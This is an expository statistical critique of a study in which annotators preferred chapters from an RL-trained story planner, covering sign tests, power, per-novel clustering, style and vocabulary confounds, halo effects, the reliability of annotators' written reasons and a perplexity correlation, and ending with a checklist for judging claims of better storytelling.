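A sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if every annotator had tossed a coin. It leaves out ties. If the leading system won k of n untied judgments, the two-sided probability is

p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2<sup>n</sup>

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judgments out of n. Doubling the sum includes equally uneven splits in the other direction. For 13 of 17, the sum is 3,214 and 2<sup>17</sup> is 131,072, so p is 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The table gives the same test for the systems with similar surface measures, at both model sizes.

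| Comparison | 7B result | p | 3B result | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Trained over Base | 13–4 | 0.049 | 9–8 | 1.00 |
| RL-Trained over Base-Reasoning | 11–6 | 0.33 | 10–6 | 0.45 |
| Base-Reasoning over Base | 12–6 | 0.24 | 12–8 | 0.50 |

Only one of the six results is significant, and it would not have been if one judgment had gone the other way, since a 12 to 5 split gives p = 0.14. If there were no real preference in any of the six comparisons, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would reach significance about 22% of the time.

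The other results don't show that the systems are equally good. If annotators in general would choose RL-Trained over Base-Reasoning 65% of the time, a study with 17 untied judgments would find a significant lead less than a quarter of the time. A study would need about 85 untied judgments to have an 80% chance of finding one.

The sign test also treats the judgments as independent, although all 20 pairs come from four novels. The paper's results by genre are detailed enough to work out the score for each novel:

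| Novel | 7B RL-Trained against Base | 7B RL-Trained against Base-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *The Mercy of Gods* | 5–0 | 3–1 |
| *The God of the Woods* | 4–0 | 2–1 |
| *Where the Dark Stands Still* | 2–2 | 3–2 |
| *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls* | 2–2 | 3–2 |

RL-Trained's whole lead over Base comes from two novels. With so few judgments, that may be a coincidence, or the trained planner may suit some books and not others. In that case, testing more chapters from the same four novels would do little to predict how the system does on a fifth. The lead over Base-Reasoning is smaller but appears in every novel.

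### Style that the study didn't measure

The same untrained model wrote the prose for RL-Trained and Base, so any systematic difference in style must have come from the plans. A plan that calls for a quarrel will produce more dialogue than one that calls for a long walk. The published plans also contain numbered headings and bold type, and the writing model may have copied some of that formatting into the chapters. Either difference could have influenced annotators without changing the averages the researchers reported.

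A program can easily measure some of these features, such as the number of headings, the share of words inside quotation marks and the average sentence length. In the psychological-depth study, average sentence length tracked preferences more closely than any other surface feature. Imagery is harder to measure. One annotator in that study praised a story for "accurate imagery/detail, good dialogue", and all seven annotators preferred it to its rival. Another annotator rejected a different story as "very stereotypical". The researchers note that qualities such as emotional explicitness and narrative polish have no standard automatic measure, and they leave hand-coding of these qualities to future work.

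Even a study that counts clichés may leave most of a preference unexplained. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), people and AI models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing were less likely to prefer an ordinarily prompted model's excerpt the more strongly a detection program classified it as AI-written. Measured features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of that link. The rest must have come from something unmeasured that affected both the detector's score and the readers' choices.

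Checking more features makes a false positive more likely. With ten unrelated features and a threshold of 0.05, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to explain the preferences when none does. Researchers should choose the features before looking at the results, or confirm a promising one with new stories. Better still, an editor could remove the headings or replace the clichés in both chapters, and new annotators could compare the edited versions. If the preference disappears, that feature was probably responsible for it.

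Whether style is a rival explanation depends on the claim. If readers preferred RL-Trained's chapters for their imagery, that would undermine the claim that it writes better plots, but not the claim that it writes better chapters, because imagery is part of what makes a chapter good.

### Vocabulary differences that the measures miss

On the question about language, annotators preferred RL-Trained to Base in 12 of 15 untied judgments, even though the two had nearly equal unique-word shares. A sign test gives p = 0.035. If the preference is real, annotators were responding to something that the unique-word share doesn't measure.

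There are plenty of candidates. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, list seven dimensions of lexical diversity that affect how varied a text seems to readers. The unique-word share, MATTR and MTLD all measure one of them, the balance between new and repeated words. Two others are the length of the text and the number of different words in it. The remaining four are:

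- evenness, or how equally the text uses its different words
- dispersion, or how far apart the repetitions of a word are
- disparity, or how much the words differ in meaning
- specialness, or the presence of particular words that make the whole text seem more varied

Two chapters about the lighthouse keeper could have the same unique-word share even though one uses "lamp" four times in a paragraph and the other spreads the four uses over several pages. The first would probably seem more repetitive. Specialness is the hardest to measure, and Kendro and colleagues left it out of their analysis, but it may be closest to what readers mean when they single out a striking phrase.

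The evidence against a real difference in language is the low agreement between annotators, with a kappa of 0.060, the lowest for any of the six questions. If annotators used two answers equally often, that kappa would mean they agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gurung and Lapata suggest that language judgments were more subjective because the chapters' vocabulary was so similar. But their agreement figures cover only the comparison of Base with Base-Reasoning, and annotators might have agreed more when comparing RL-Trained with Base.

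Low agreement doesn't rule out a real preference on average. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 516 college-educated readers hardly agreed on which excerpts were better written (kappa 0.08), yet they clearly favoured the AI excerpts overall. The trained writers had a kappa of 0.58 on faithfulness to an author's style, so people can agree about style when the differences are large enough. But finding a weak average preference among readers who disagree takes far more than 15 judgments. Readers may also want different things from prose, as Marco and colleagues suspected of lay readers and experts.

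Annotators may also have liked a chapter for other reasons and preferred its language as a result, which psychologists call a halo effect. A halo effect can't explain all the answers, because annotators preferred RL-Trained overall in 13 judgments but preferred its characters in only seven. In at least six judgments, someone chose RL-Trained overall without choosing its characters. The psychological-depth study had a similar result. On the three pairs where all seven annotators preferred the same story, only three of the seven judged that story to have the more complex narrative.

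Answers about language could still be more prone to the halo effect than answers about characters, because "rich" is vaguer than "consistent". RL-Trained's scores on language (12–3) and creativity (13–3) were close to its overall score (13–4). Either annotators preferred its chapters because of the language and creativity, or they already preferred the chapters and rated both qualities generously. To test this, researchers could show new readers a short passage from each chapter, without the story information, and ask only about the language. If RL-Trained still led, it would be unlikely that readers chose it because they liked its plot.

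### Annotators' written reasons

Annotators in the next-chapter study also explained their answers, and Gurung and Lapata published one sample reason for each question. In a comparison with Base-Reasoning, one annotator credited the RL-Trained chapter with "more varied and richer language" and cited the phrase "turned into a knife". The general praise is weak evidence about vocabulary because it repeats the wording of the question. The cited phrase is more useful because another reader can check for it in both chapters.

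The published reasons about plot, development and creativity were also given for preferring RL-Trained to Base-Reasoning, and all three concern *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*. The reasons about plot and creativity both praise the girls' secret attempt to find a spell. If the same annotator wrote both, liking that storyline may have determined both answers. That would be a preference for story content, as the authors concluded, but the two answers should count as one piece of evidence. In the only published reason for an overall preference, the annotator preferred a Base chapter to an RL-Trained one. Six samples are too few to tell which reasons were typical, and the authors used the reasons only to check that annotators were taking the task seriously.

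People can also write convincing reasons for choices they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain the choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which was muddled and called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

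Reasons written after an unnoticed swap were about as long as genuine ones. The next-chapter study screened out annotators whose reasons averaged fewer than ten words, but that wouldn't catch reasons like these. Wu also describes an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position. Annotators who favoured longer chapters might also never mention length.

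There are reasons to trust the next-chapter annotators more than Wu's experiment suggests. No one swapped their choices, and they spent half an hour on each pair. Even in that experiment, some people who missed a swap gave reasons that matched their original choice, so their explanations still reflected what they had read.

Reasons about vocabulary may be especially easy to adapt to a verdict, although the evidence comes from AI judges. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had language models compare the same two passages twice, once with the correct author labels and once with the labels swapped. When a model's explanations mentioned word choice or spelling both times, they supported opposite passages in about 30% of cases, compared with 9% for explanations about clarity. The labels also shifted human participants' choices by 13.7 percentage points towards the passage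 labelled as human-written, but the researchers didn't ask them for reasons.

Annotators' written reasons are most useful when they make claims that someone can check. A researcher could list every specific feature that annotators mention, such as a plot event or a line of dialogue. A second reader, who doesn't know which chapter won, could then look for each one in both chapters. If annotators often praise the winner for something the loser also has, their reasons probably don't explain their choices.

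### Better storytelling

Training changed only the planner in RL-Trained, so any improvement in storytelling should be clearest in plot, development and characters. The table shows the judgments on each question at both model sizes, excluding ties.

| Question | 7B, RL-Trained against Base | 3B, RL-Trained against Base | 7B, RL-Trained against Base-Reasoning | 3B, RL-Trained against Base-Reasoning |
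|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 9–8 | 10–5 | 10–6 | 8–6 |
| Development | 9–8 | 10–5 | 10–5 | 8–6 |
| Characters | 7–8 | 9–8 | 8–5 | 9–4 |
| Creativity | 13–3 | 7–6 | 12–5 | 5–8 |
| Language | 12–3 | 7–8 | 10–7 | 6–8 |
| Overall | 13–4 | 9–8 | 11–6 | 10–6 |

With the 7B models, RL-Trained leads Base most on creativity and language, which would be surprising if training mainly improved plotting. With the 3B models, it leads on plot and development but is roughly level on creativity and language. Training may help larger models in a different way, or 15 or so judgments per question may be too few to show a stable pattern.

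The comparison with Base-Reasoning is more consistent. RL-Trained leads on plot, development and characters at both sizes, as we would expect from better planning. None of these leads is significant alone, and they are far from independent because the same annotators answered all the questions. They are still better evidence of improved storytelling than the larger lead over Base, because this comparison isolates the effect of training the planner.

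The 3B results weaken the case. RL-Trained matched Base on the surface measures about as closely at 3B as at 7B, but its lead over Base fell to 9–8. Across both sizes, RL-Trained beat Base by 22 to 12, which gives p of about 0.12. Gurung and Lapata suggest that larger models are better at learning useful reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and testing it would take a third model size or many more judgments.

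The authors' other evidence is a correlation between annotators' preferences and how much a plan helped a model predict the novel's real next chapter. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the words that actually follow:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without the plan) × 100

If a plan reduces perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. The trained 7B planner's average improvement ranged from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction.

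The researchers pooled 60 judgments from the three 7B comparisons that didn't involve SFT. They scored each judgment 0 if the annotator preferred the Base chapter, 1 if they had no preference and 2 if they preferred the chapter written with reasoning. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 with improvement (p = 0.01, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.08 to 0.54), so chapters written with reasoning tended to do better when their plans anticipated more of what the novelist wrote.

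This is the most direct support for the storytelling explanation, because improvement depends on what the plan contains, not on the length or vocabulary of the generated chapter. Several problems limit it:

- The 60 judgments appear to cover the same 20 points in the novels three times each, so they are not 60 independent observations and the true uncertainty is larger.
- The scoring doesn't fit the comparison between RL-Trained and Base-Reasoning, where both chapters were written with reasoning, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled those 20 judgments.
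- Plans that help prediction might also lead to longer chapters or more dialogue, and the researchers didn't adjust for either.
- The score also rewards generic advice, a problem that Gurung and colleagues later addressed with their revised reward.

Pooling the three comparisons is less of a concern. It could create a correlation if one comparison had both much better plans and much stronger preferences, as happened with the two model families in the psychological-depth study. Here the margins were similar in all three, so differences between the comparisons could account for only about 0.1 of the 0.33 correlation. Repeating the analysis with the revised reward, adjusted for length differences, would show how much of the correlation remains.

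### Questions to ask about a claim of better storytelling

When researchers report that one system's stories won and that the surface measures matched, a reader can ask these questions in order. The later questions matter much less if the lead could easily be due to chance.

1. How many untied judgments are there, and would the lead survive if one or two had gone the other way?
2. How many prompts, novels and annotators do the judgments come from, and does the lead depend on only a few of them?
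3. Did the researchers measure the same stories that annotators read, and can they rule out a difference large enough to matter?
4. Within pairs, did annotators tend to choose the longer or more varied story?
5. Which visible features, such as sentence length, dialogue or formatting, did the researchers leave out?
6. Are the largest leads on the questions that the new method should affect, and did several annotators agree on those answers?
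7. Do the written reasons name details that another reader can find in the winning story and not in the losing one?
8. Does the result hold for another model, another set of prompts or another group of readers?

Gurung and Lapata wrote that annotators "were not biased towards longer/more varied stories". A careful author could have written: "RL-Trained's chapters were similar in average length and vocabulary to those of the two untrained systems, so a simple preference for longer or more varied chapters is unlikely to explain its leads. However, we did not test whether either feature influenced individual choices, and the lead over Base-Reasoning could be due to chance."
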